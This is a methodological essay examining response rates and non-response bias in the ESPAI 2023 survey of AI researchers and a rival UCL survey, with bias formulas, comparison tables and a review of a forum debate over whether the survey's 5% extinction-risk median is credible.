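The response rate for ESPAI 2023 depends mainly on the choice of denominator, and the choice of numerator hardly changes it. AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses, and 1,607 of the emails bounced or failed. It divided the 2,778 people who answered at least one question by the remaining 18,459 addresses, for a response rate of 15.0%. Including the undelivered emails lowers the rate to 13.8%.

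AAPOR warns against assuming that people whose email bounces are ineligible, and a researcher whose address has changed since 2022 still published in 2022. The same AAPOR document also defines the population of an email survey as the people on the list who have a working address, which would allow AI Impacts to drop the bounces. However, Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as researchers who published in top venues and don't mention working addresses, so the 13.8% rate, which includes the bounces, fits their description better. A very strict critic would also count the roughly 1,700 researchers whose addresses AI Impacts never found, which lowers the rate to 12.7%.

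"Answered at least one question" is nearly as generous a rule as the UCL team's, and AAPOR wouldn't automatically accept one answer as a partial response either. It makes little difference here, because 2,650 of the 2,778 reached the end. Counting only those 2,650 gives 14.4% of the working addresses, or 13.2% of all of them. (Finishing here means seeing the last question, but respondents skipped few questions along the way.)

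We can also estimate from the counts how many people opened the questionnaire, which is the nearest equivalent to the UCL team's starts. If 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering, the 2,778 who answered are the other 85%, so around 3,270 people looked. That is 17.7% of the working addresses and 16.3% of all addresses. The estimate is rough because Grace says only "around 15%", and it may be slightly too low for the comparison because a UCL respondent could have counted as a start before seeing any question.

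### How much of the gap is real

Grace compared a 15% response rate for her own survey with a 4% rate for her rival's. The 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes bounced emails from the denominator. The 4% counts only people who finished the survey and whose responses the team kept, and it includes any bounced emails in the denominator. She therefore used a generous rate for her own survey and the strictest available rate for the other. Each of the table's first three rows applies the same rule to both surveys and includes all emails in the denominator.

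| Who counts as having responded | UCL survey | ESPAI 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened the questionnaire | 7.6% | about 16.3% | 2.1 |
| People who finished it | 5.3% | 13.2% | 2.5 |
| People whose responses the team analysed | 4.3% | 13.8% | 3.2 |
| Grace's comparison, with mixed rules | 4.3% | 15.0% | 3.5 |

The row for people who finished gives the best comparison, because both teams report that count directly and it doesn't depend on a threshold for partial responses. The gap in that row is 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the 10.8 points in Grace's comparison. Her complaint still holds, but less strongly, because ESPAI 2023's response rate was two and a half times the UCL survey's rather than three and a half times.

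Comparing the two published figures, 7.6% and 15%, is misleading in the opposite direction. The ratio falls to two only because the UCL figure counts every started survey as a response.

Outdated addresses probably account for only a point or two of the remaining gap between the UCL survey and ESPAI 2023. The UCL team's list went back to January 2020, so more of its addresses may have been out of date, and the methods section gives no count of bounced emails. If a fifth of the UCL emails failed, 6.7% of the people who received one finished the survey. To match ESPAI 2023's 14.4% on the same basis, about 63% of the UCL emails would have had to fail, compared with the 8% that failed in ESPAI 2023.

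The difference in completion rates, 95% for ESPAI against 70%, shrinks even more. If ESPAI's starters include the people who looked at the survey and left, its completion rate falls to about 81%, which reduces the difference from 25 percentage points to about 11.

### The rates of the other surveys

The other teams followed rules of their own, so the rates in this table are only roughly comparable.

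| Survey | Responded | Invited | Rate | Who counts as having responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 88 | 49% | Anyone who responded |
| Müller and Bostrom: general-intelligence conferences | 72 | 111 | 65% | Anyone who responded |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association for AI | 26 | 250 | 10% | Anyone who responded |
| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most-cited authors | 29 | 100 | 29% | Anyone who responded |
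| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 1,634 | 22% | Anyone who responded |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 | about 3,000 | 17% | Anyone who completed some part |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | about 4,271 | 17% | Anyone who responded, finished or not |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | tens of thousands | probably under 8% | Unclear |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 582 | 10,550 | 5.5% | Anyone who completed the first question |
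| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | roughly 29,000, inferred from the rate | 8% | Unclear |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 | – | – | – |
| AAAI panel | 475 | – | – | – |

The last two rows have no rate because O'Donovan and colleagues, who quote the totals, don't quote a number of invitations to go with them. For the AAAI panel, a rate would make sense only if the organisers wrote to a fixed list of members. If a survey spreads through an open link, nobody knows how many people saw it, and there is nothing to divide by. AAPOR considers response rates close to meaningless for samples of that kind. (The UCL survey's rate is meaningful despite the "convenience" label, thanks to the random draw.)

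Müller and Bostrom's pooled response rate was 31%, the highest of any survey here, but response rates differed widely between the groups invited. People from the general-intelligence conferences, the group keenest on the subject, received 20% of the invitations and sent 42% of the responses, while members of the Greek association, the largest group, received 46% of the invitations and sent 15% of the responses. The conference group was thus more than six times as likely to respond, so the high pooled rate is not evidence that this survey was the most representative in the table.

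Whether ESPAI's response rate fell or rose between its two middle rounds, in 2022 and 2023, depends on whether unfinished responses count. The rate fell from 17% to 14% if we count everyone who responded, but rose from 12.5% to 13.2% if we count only people who finished. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 finished, a completion rate of 73%, which is close to the UCL survey's.

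The entry for ESPAI 2024 is an inference, because AI Impacts lists 1,580 respondents on its website but not the number of people it invited. AI Impacts does say in a footnote to its FAQ that only a handful of people "out of tens of thousands" used a link it offered that year to those who didn't want to take part. If that means at least 20,000 people were invited, the response rate was below 8%, little more than half the 2023 figure. "Tens of thousands" is imprecise, and the 1,580 may exclude people who didn't finish, so this estimate is worth checking before anyone relies on it. If it is right, Grace's criticism of the UCL survey's response rate would apply almost as strongly to the latest round of her own survey.

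O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL compare their response rate of 7.6% with Bao and colleagues' 8%. They note that Bao's team wrote only to corresponding authors while theirs wrote to all authors, and conclude from the similar rates that this decision made almost no difference. The conclusion holds only if both teams counted responses in the same way, and O'Donovan and colleagues don't say what the 8% includes. If it includes only completed questionnaires, the comparable UCL figure is 5.3%, and writing to every author may have lowered the team's response rate by a third. That would be unsurprising, since other authors may feel less addressed by a survey about the field than the corresponding author does.

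### What rate to expect

Grace argues that ESPAI 2023's 15% response rate is broadly typical or high for a survey of its type. Her main evidence is Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys. Hamilton also found that surveys with larger invitation lists tended to have lower response rates, and AI Impacts reads his analysis as predicting around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. ESPAI 2023 exceeded that rate, while the UCL survey fell below it.

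Hamilton's 2003 median is a weak standard. The analysis is a white paper offering guidance for industry, hosted on the website of a survey product called SuperSurvey, according to the reference list in Grace and colleagues. It was also 20 years old when AI Impacts ran the survey, and AAPOR describes steep falls in response rates in recent decades for surveys of every design, so the median is poor evidence of how many people answer an unexpected email now.

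The size of a mailing list doesn't itself discourage people from responding, because they can't tell whether 200 or 100,000 others got the same email. Small lists probably get higher response rates because they tend to consist of a company's customers or staff, who know the sender, while large lists tend to consist of strangers. AI Impacts and the UCL team both wrote to strangers, so the UCL list being five times as long doesn't explain its lower response rate, except to the extent that the extra people had a weaker connection to the field.

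Recent surveys of scientists are a better guide, although there are few to choose from. In August 2025 the physics publisher IOP Publishing emailed 30,570 researchers who had reviewed or co-authored a paper for its journals in the previous six months. Its *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports 348 responses, a rate of 1.1%, despite this recent contact and two reminders. The survey was open for only two weeks, and one publisher's experience isn't a norm, but it makes a 5% response rate look less poor.

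The survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* is the closest match to ESPAI 2023. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues drew a random sample from the same sampling frame, people who had published at six venues in 2022. Like AI Impacts, they offered $50 and kept the invitation vague. Of the 10,550 emails they sent, 9,407 were delivered. They followed AI Impacts in excluding bounced emails from the response rate, so their reported 6.2% is directly comparable to ESPAI 2023's 15.0%.

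An almost identical population, offered the same payment, responded at well under half the rate seven months later. Some of these researchers had presumably just taken ESPAI 2023 and were tired of surveys. The questionnaire was also longer, with a median completion time of 30 minutes, while Grace describes hers as taking about 15. Whatever the reason, using AI Impacts' list and payment does not guarantee a 15% response rate.

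Only 502 people finished that survey, which is 4.8% of those invited. The UCL team, which paid nothing, got 5.3%.

Most surveys of AI researchers fielded or published since 2023 with an available response rate had rates between about 5% and 8%. ESPAI 2023 is the exception, with a higher rate of 15% (or 13%). The UCL survey's rate is typical for the period.

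## How much a low response rate can distort a result

About 5% of the people the UCL team invited finished its survey. For ESPAI 2023 the figure was 13%, or 15% as AI Impacts counts it. The response rate alone isn't enough to work out how wrong either survey's results are, because the error also depends on how the invited people who didn't finish would have answered.

Let $r$ be the response rate, $\bar y_R$ the respondents' average answer and $\bar y_N$ the average that the non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is $r\bar y_R+(1-r)\bar y_N$, so the respondents' average is off by

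$$\bar y_R-\big[r\bar y_R+(1-r)\bar y_N\big]=(1-r)(\bar y_R-\bar y_N)$$

The coverage formula also applies here, with people who didn't answer in place of people missing from the list. At a response rate of 15%, the bias is 85% of the difference between people who answered and people who didn't. At 5.3%, it is 95%. Because these percentages are close, the size of the bias in each survey depends almost entirely on the difference between the two groups, which nobody has observed.

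Survey statisticians often use another version, which doesn't divide people into fixed camps. Each invited person $i$ has some probability of answering, $\rho_i$, called a response propensity. In a large survey, the respondents' average comes out close to everyone's average weighted by these probabilities, so the bias is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i\rho_i y_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}-\bar y=\frac{\overline{\rho y}-\bar\rho\,\bar y}{\bar\rho}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho,y)}{\bar\rho}$$

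The covariance is positive if people with higher values of $y$ are more likely to answer. If busy people ignore surveys but have the same opinions as idle people, the covariance is zero and a 5% response rate does not bias the result.

Suppose a quarter of the researchers on a list hold some view, and they respond to a survey with probability 24% while everyone else responds with probability 12%. The overall response rate is then 15%, and holders of the view make up 40% of respondents, 15 percentage points more than their share of the list. The covariance between holding the view and the probability of responding is $0.25\times 0.75\times(0.24-0.12)=0.0225$, and dividing it by the response rate of 0.15 gives the same 15 points.

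Suppose the organisers send more reminders and double everyone's chance of answering, to 48% and 24%. The response rate doubles to 30%, but 40% of respondents still hold the view, so the bias is unchanged. In the first formula, the share of non-respondents is smaller, but they differ more from the respondents, and the two changes cancel out.

### The range a survey leaves open

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 40% of those respondents hold a particular view. Respondents who hold the view then make up 6% of everyone invited (40% of 15%). The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the non-respondents hold the view, to 91%, if all of them do.

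The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't respond, here 85 percentage points. Even a survey with a 60% response rate would leave a range from 24% to 64%. To get a useful answer from a voluntary survey, we have to assume something about the people who didn't respond.

A convenient assumption is that holders of the view were $k$ times as likely to answer as everyone else. If $q$ is the share of respondents who hold it, the true share is

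$$p=\frac{q}{q+k(1-q)}$$

When 40% of respondents hold a view ($q$ = 40%), the true share is about 31% if people who hold it were 1.5 times as likely to answer as people who don't, 25% if they were twice as likely and 18% if they were three times as likely. If they were less likely to answer by the same factors, the true share is about 50%, 57% or 67%.

The response rate limits how large $k$ can be, although it doesn't appear in this formula. If 70% of those invited answer and 40% of the respondents hold the view, $k$ can't exceed 1.7, the value it reaches when everyone invited who holds the view has answered. At the same 40%, the limit is about 10 for a response rate of 15% and about 31 for 5.3%. A low response rate therefore allows a large bias but isn't evidence of one, since $k$ could be 1 at any response rate.

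### How large the bias tends to be

Researchers can measure non-response bias directly when they have information about the people who didn't answer, for example from official records that cover the whole sample. Groves (2006) compiled 30 studies that did this and found that bias was common, but that the response rate was a poor guide to its size. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) extended the work to 959 estimates from 59 surveys and again found very little correlation between response rate and bias. They also found less bias in self-completed questionnaires than in interviews, which is mildly reassuring for surveys sent by email.

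The correlation is weak partly because a survey has a single response rate but many questions, and some answers can be badly biased while others are nearly right. The Pew Research Center found this in American phone polls with low response rates. The polls were about right on party and religion, but overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year by about 16 points, presumably because people who take part in such organisations are also more willing to answer polls.

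Because of this, Brick and Tourangeau reanalysed Groves and Peytcheva's data with one combined bias score for each of the 59 surveys. They found a stronger relationship between bias and response rate, but according to *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), their results depended somewhat on how they combined the estimates. A low response rate is a reason to expect more bias on average across a survey's questions, but it doesn't help much to identify which answers are wrong.

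Raising the response rate doesn't reliably help either. In a review, the US National Academies found no proof that efforts to raise a survey's response rate automatically reduce its bias, and warned that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may even increase bias for some estimates. In six British household surveys, the answers of people who responded at the first call differed from the final results by an average of 1.6% across 559 variables, and the difference fell to 0.4% after five calls. However, this comparison leaves out people who never responded, so it can't measure the bias caused by their absence.

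Most of this evidence comes from surveys that had response rates much higher than 5% or 15% and covered subjects on which the truth is known. Pew could find the error in its phone polls because government surveys with high response rates had asked the same questions. No such benchmark exists for what AI researchers think about extinction. Among the topics Pew compared, club membership seems a closer parallel than religion to a researcher's interest in the long-run future of AI, because that interest could affect both whether the researcher takes a survey on the subject and how they answer it.

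### The 5% median in ESPAI 2023

The best-known result of ESPAI 2023 is that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar. This result is wrong for researchers as a whole if fewer than half of them would give 5% or more. How much more likely to respond would the more worried researchers have to be to produce this error?

Grace and colleagues say that a majority gave 5% or more on the questions specifically about extinction, but their paper doesn't give the exact share. The closest available figure is the 57.8% who gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. Setting $p$ to one half in the formula above gives

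$$k=\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{0.578}{0.422}\approx 1.37$$

So the true median is below 5% if people who would give 5% or more were over 1.37 times as likely to respond as the rest. With an overall response rate of 15%, a ratio of 1.37 means that about 17% of the more worried group responded, compared with 13% of the less worried group.

The table shows what larger ratios would do to this result and to the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance.

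| Worried researchers' likelihood of responding, relative to the rest | True share giving 5% or more | True share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

The required ratio may be somewhat higher for the questions directly about extinction. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more on those, compared with 38% here, so the share giving 5% or more was probably higher too. If that share was 65%, the required ratio would be 1.86. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

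One of the three extinction questions, about humans losing control of AI systems, had a median of 10%. That median is much more sensitive to nonresponse. Only 51% of those asked gave 10% or more, so correcting for nonresponse would lower the median if researchers with such answers were just 5% or so more likely to respond than the others.

Researchers could still be concerned even if the median were slightly below 5%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the new median might be 2% or 3%, and with a ratio of 1.5, nearly half of researchers would still give 5% or more. The claim that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously can hold even with a good deal of selection, but the claim that most of them give it at least 5% can hold only if there was little selection.

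AI Impacts argues that the result isn't due to worried researchers being more likely to respond, because the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

### Is a survey with a 15% response rate worth citing?

In January 2024, Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the results of ESPAI 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible. A commenter called lilly, who had run surveys before, replied that readers should hardly change their minds because of it. The argument had roughly these steps:

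1. Response rates below about 70% raise concerns about non-response bias, and at 15% nobody can rule it out.
2. Many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI risk, and these people may not have opened the survey.
3. They would have answered differently from those who did.
4. It is no defence that expert surveys often get low response rates. The median of 26% that Grace cites is a lot higher than 15%, and few other large surveys pay participants nearly as much.
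5. People therefore shouldn't cite the survey just because it persuades readers who won't check the details.

The worst-case bounds show that the second half of step 1 is correct. lilly supports the first half by citing medical journals that require response rates above 60% or 65%. But these are editorial policies, and Groves's findings suggest that the response rate alone is a poor test of bias. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, since researchers who aren't worried will mostly give lower probabilities. Step 4 only rebuts the defence that the response rate is typical, and a typical rate could still produce a biased result.

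The argument depends mostly on step 2, which lilly supports by citing conversations with two computer science professors. One of them felt that the previous survey's results didn't match what friends and colleagues said. Grace asked why this was a less biased source than the survey. It seems unlikely to be, because a professor's friends and colleagues are a small convenience sample. Lilly also suggests that respondents were probably younger, lower paid and more often in universities, but these differences would bias the result only if the groups also have different opinions, and the bias could go in either direction.

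Even if the first four steps are correct, concluding that the survey should barely change anyone's mind requires an estimate of the bias. Someone who had believed that only 10% of researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would have to explain why 38% of respondents did. Selection can explain the difference only if those researchers were 5.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

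Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked lilly for numbers. He considered a case in which 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar, and worried researchers are three times as likely to respond. The true share would be about 20%, he said (18% by the formula). That would be a significant revision, but probably comparable to other sources of error in the survey. He also thought a threefold difference "implausibly large", and that even a twofold one would be surprising, for several reasons:

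- The invitation described the subject as progress in AI, so there was no obvious way for views about risk to affect participation that strongly.
- Participants got paid, which attracts people regardless of their views.
- The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were around 1.5 to 1, and he would expect differences between opinion groups to be similar. The 40% might then really be 30% or 50%.
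- A twofold effect would run into what statisticians call the piranha problem. If many traits each had a large effect on the same behaviour, the effects would interfere with one another, so most of them must be small.

Christiano admits that he doesn't have "much to go on". His figure of 1.5 is based on traits such as seniority and working in industry, and nobody has measured the same ratio for opinions about risk. The piranha argument shows that few traits can have large effects on who takes a survey about the future of AI, but a person's opinion about the future of AI may well be one of them.

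He also appeals to the size of correlations in other fields, and here it helps to convert the ratios into correlations. If $\phi$ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding a view, and $p$ is the true share who hold it, the propensity formula becomes

$$\text{bias}=\phi\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

At a 15% response rate, with 40% of respondents holding the view, if people who hold it are 1.5 times as likely to respond as people who don't, the correlation between holding the view and responding is only 0.08. Ratios of 2 and 3 correspond to correlations of 0.15 and 0.24. A correlation of 0.15 isn't remarkable in social science, so a twofold difference in response rates is more plausible than it sounds.

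A threefold effect would still require a fairly direct link between opinion and participation. Suppose that interest in the future of AI has a correlation of 0.2 with taking the survey and 0.3 with giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If interest is the only link between participation and opinion, their correlation is about 0.06. That would inflate the share giving 5% or more by about seven points, which is almost all of the 7.8 points by which the reported 57.8% exceeds half. These correlations are invented, but they suggest that Christiano is right about threefold effects and that the headline median could still be too high. Any ratio above 1.37 would bring the median below 5%, and his own preferred ratio is 1.5.

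Christiano also points out that non-response interferes less with comparisons over time. The share of respondents giving a 10% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond in both years, the true share fell from 38% to 29%, nearly the same drop. But if that ratio was 1.5 in 2022 and 1 in 2023, the true share was 38% in both years. AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023 and many more of them finished the survey, so the ratio may well have changed.

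The two sides came closest to agreeing on a different survey design. Lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. If 30% responded, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 lilly estimated for ESPAI 2023. The margin of error would grow from about 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but this would be worth accepting if the higher payment brought in people with different views. Christiano agreed that this could be a good way to measure non-response bias. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried offering $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

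### The same test for the UCL survey

The UCL survey had a lower response rate than ESPAI 2023, so anyone who dismisses ESPAI 2023 because of its response rate should also dismiss the UCL survey. That includes the finding by O'Donovan and colleagues that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. This finding is based on 3,718 answers from 99,516 invitations. Without assumptions about the 96% who didn't answer, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

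One can easily make a version of lilly's second step for this survey too. The UCL team belongs to a department of science and technology studies, and its questionnaire was about values and the public's role in AI. Researchers who care about present-day social questions may have been keener to answer than those who worry about extinction. This is plausible but unproved, like the corresponding claim about ESPAI.

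The 3% result, however, holds up much better than the ESPAI median under plausible amounts of selection. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be 5.8%. If they were a third as likely, it would be 8.5%. Their share would reach 10% only if the others were 3.6 times as likely to respond, and a majority only if the others were 32 times as likely. Christiano's defence of ESPAI 2023 thus works better for the rival survey, despite its lower response rate, because 3% is far from any figure that would change the conclusion.

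The UCL team's comparisons between groups are less secure. Among respondents, 8% of women and 4% of men worried most about bias in AI systems. Differences in response rates would explain this gap if women with this worry were about twice as likely to respond as other women, while men with this worry were no more likely to respond than other men.

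## Efforts to reduce and measure non-response bias

While a survey is running, its organisers can try to make the decision to take part depend as little as possible on what people think about AI. Afterwards, they can look for signs that these views affected participation anyway. Without this second step, even a team that did the first very well may not know whether it worked. In October 2025, Grace objected that the UCL team had apparently reported neither step.

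### Payment, reminders and timing

For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues first told everyone on their list that a survey was coming and talked to those who replied with concerns. A few days later, they sent each person a private link and offered $50, or an equivalent gift card or donation, for completing the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They sent most people who didn't respond four reminders over the next eight days. O'Donovan and colleagues sent one invitation and two reminders over a month, and did not pay participants.

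Payment should reduce bias because it gives people a reason to answer that has nothing to do with their opinions. AI Impacts tested whether payment at least raises the response rate by offering $50 to a pilot group of about 1,000 people (5% of the list) and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group had "substantially higher response rates", so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Grace and colleagues don't report the two rates.

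Pew Research Center also decided to pay respondents after a poor start. According to its report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew sent its first 600 invitations in August 2024 and got very few interviews. It paused until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation, and offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people. Pew then made the payment standard and sent three reminders. It emailed 7,933 people in all, a number missing from the UCL team's account of the survey, so its 1,013 responses amount to about 13%. Since 13.2% of the people on AI Impacts' list finished ESPAI 2023, at least two recent surveys have done much better than 8%. The UCL team fielded its survey in June and July without payment, under conditions similar to those of Pew's first attempt.

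However, a higher response rate doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Finding out whether payment brought in people with different views would require comparing the answers of the paid and unpaid groups, which neither team reports doing. AI Impacts' groups were probably too small for this comparison. If 15% of one group and 8% of the other had answered, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 14 percentage points.

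The response rate to AI Impacts' 2022 survey rose from 8–9% after the first emails to about 17% after several reminders. The additional responses could have reduced non-response bias only if the people who sent them differed from those who had replied to the first emails.

Grace gives no numbers for the trial in which a $100 payment seemed to lower the response rate, so readers can't tell whether the effect was real or due to chance. It would be surprising if doubling the payment put people off, unless the larger sum made the email look like a scam. In her FAQ, she says AI Impacts could still pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. That experiment would be very useful if the team randomised the payments and compared the answers as well as the response rates. If a group with a 30% response rate gave the same answers as one with 15%, selection bias would be much less of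 a concern.

### Does it help to hide the topic?

Interest in a survey's topic can only affect whether people respond if they know what the topic is. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) explains that the ESPAI team left the survey's content and goals out of the 2016 invitation for this reason. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Other teams have been more open about their surveys' topics.

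| Survey | Payment | Reminders | What the invitation revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | None mentioned in the letter | 2 | The future of AI, and a forthcoming book on superintelligence |
| ESPAI 2016 | A financial reward | – | Neither content nor goals |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | One respondent in ten won $250 | – | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | $50 | 4 for most people | "The future of AI progress" |
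| Pew Research Center | $25 after the pilot stage | 3 | The topic, with emphasis on why it matters |
| UCL survey | None | 2 | – |

Pew rewrote its invitation to stress the topic, which is a sensible way to get more responses but appeals most to people who already care about the topic. AI Impacts used a duller invitation so that people's opinions would have less effect on whether they took part. That was the better choice for a survey whose best-known result concerns human extinction.

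The topic of ESPAI 2023 wasn't well hidden, though. Grace and colleagues concede that their emails named some of the authors and their affiliations and linked to past surveys, which had attracted a lot of public attention, so anyone who knew the series could guess the topic. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence, and that few people seem to recognise the organisers. In 2024, four respondents mentioned Grace by name in free-text answers, and two of them said they were familiar with her. This is weak evidence that few people recognise the organisers, because most people who recognise a name don't mention it in a comment, and those who recognised it and deleted the email couldn't leave one.

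Grace has a better argument from the 2016 survey, which ran when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome then, as in 2022 and 2023, so the organisation's later fame can't have produced the figure. But the 5% is less stable than it looks from the ESPAI series alone. A different team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors nearly the same question in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a median of 2%. The gap may not be due to selection, because that team used a slightly weaker definition of human-level AI for most respondents and ran its survey in a different year.

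AI Impacts also tried different senders in 2022, when Grace sent invitations with various logos and affiliations: the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute (which studied existential risks), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (known for its warnings about AI and extinction), AI Impacts, or none. The logos made no clear difference to the response rate. The response rate was especially high when the affiliation was Oxford alone and especially low when it was Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute, but Grace attributes this to noise.

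She says this "was not a careful scientific experiment". She sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and concentrated on the versions that seemed to be working. If each batch had gone to 100 people, two versions would have had to differ by nearly eight percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

A useful trial would compare the answers that people give under different logos, because response rates alone would not show whether a logo biases the sample, even in a large, careful trial. Suppose half of the researchers on a list are worried about extinction, and 8.5% of both the worried and the unworried answer an email with no logo. If the email carried the logo of an organisation known for such worries, perhaps 11% of the worried researchers and 6% of the others would answer. The overall response rate would still be 8.5%, but 65%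 of respondents would be worried instead of 50%.

A vague invitation also can't prevent bias once recipients open the questionnaire and see the questions. Grace and colleagues report that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened ESPAI 2023 answered nothing. These people could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so Grace considers the possible bias small. It is small only if most of them left for reasons other than the mention of extinction. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%. If that were true of only half, and the other half would have answered like the respondents, the share would be about 53%.

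At least one prominent researcher declined to take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, "as in previous years", so he evidently knew the series. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, the kind of sceptic a vague invitation should bring in, took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

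### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

The organisers have a list of everyone they invited, so they can look up public facts about people who didn't answer. Three surveys of AI researchers have done this, using sources such as academic websites and citation databases.

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. (They count only 352 respondents elsewhere; the larger number may include people who started the survey but didn't finish.) Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents. On average, respondents were 8.6 years past the start of their doctorates and had about 2,740 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,530 citations for non-respondents. The paper describes these differences as small, but a 40% gap in citations is substantial. However, neither citations nor seniority predicted when people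 expected high-level machine intelligence. The trait that did predict it was the region where someone took their first degree, and the two groups were similar in this respect, with 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents having studied at Asian universities.

According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 team looked up 446 non-respondents and adjusted its tests for the number of traits compared. Respondents were again less established, with a lower h-index, which measures how many well-cited papers a person has. They also worked in universities more often. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

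For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These figures are uncertain. AI Impacts describes the 66% for women as a comparison with the average response rate, whereas the paper compares respondents with non-respondents. If the paper is right, women responded at about 70% of the average rate. The FAQ also applies the 84% to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, which isn't the same group as people who are in Asia now. Only about one person in ten was a woman, so with samples of this size, the true ratio for women could be anywhere between about 45% and 100% from chance alone.

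All three comparisons support Margaret Mitchell's guess in Scientific American that busy senior people ignore such emails and more junior people answer them. A $50 payment presumably also means less to a senior scientist at an AI company than to a doctoral student.

The effect on the extinction results seems slight. Citations made almost no difference to the answers, and the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was only about ten percentage points lower among people with at least 20 years in their area. If these people made up 10% of the respondents and 15% of the list, correcting for the difference would lower the overall figure by half a percentage point. Comparing averages can't settle Mitchell's other concern, that the survey may miss the wisdom of experienced people.

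None of these checks can detect a difference in opinion that is unrelated to age, sex, region, employer or citations. Two researchers of the same age at the same university may disagree about AI, and if only the worried one answers, the demographic comparison will not show the bias. Grace and colleagues wrote that, for the 2016 survey, they could rule out a large bias from the traits they had measured but not from others.

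### Weighting

When a group is too small among the respondents, the analysts can count its members more heavily. Each member of a group gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\text{the group's share of the list}}{\text{the group's share of the respondents}}$$

If women make up 10% of the list and 6.6% of the respondents, weighting the responses to match the list counts each woman about 1.5 times and each man about 0.96 times. This makes the results slightly less precise, because they depend more on fewer people. In this example, the effect would be like losing 2% of the sample.

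Grace and colleagues report no weighted results for ESPAI 2023, but their figures are enough to estimate the effect of weighting. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points on some question, a large gap, weighting by gender would change the overall result by only about 0.7 points. Weighting by region would have a larger effect. If people with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, their share of the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence should be about 46% instead of 39%. Their forecast was 11 years earlier, so weighting would bring the overall date forward by somewhat under a year. AI Impacts adds that this group also had higher median answers on extinction, so weighting would make the field look slightly more worried, whereas critics suspect that non-response bias makes it look more worried than it is.

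Pew Research Center weighted its survey of the American public but not its survey of experts, because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of the AI expert population. Without those figures, weighted results shouldn't be claimed to represent all AI experts. Weighting may still be worthwhile, since a team can find out the makeup of its own list and weight respondents to match it.

Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. If the women who answered were more worried than the women who didn't, giving them more weight would not correct this bias and could make the overall result less accurate. Weighting therefore corrects only the imbalances that the demographic comparison can detect, which were minor in ESPAI 2023.

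### Asking the people who did not answer

A more direct method is to take a random sample of non-respondents and work hard to get answers from them. If everyone in that sample answers, their average can be used to estimate the average for all non-respondents. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 58% of them hold some view. The organisers then persuade a random sample of 300 non-respondents to answer, and only 45% of them hold it. The estimate for everyone invited is then 47%, with a margin of error of about five points. The organisers would learn more about non-response from these 300 people than from thousands of additional volunteers.

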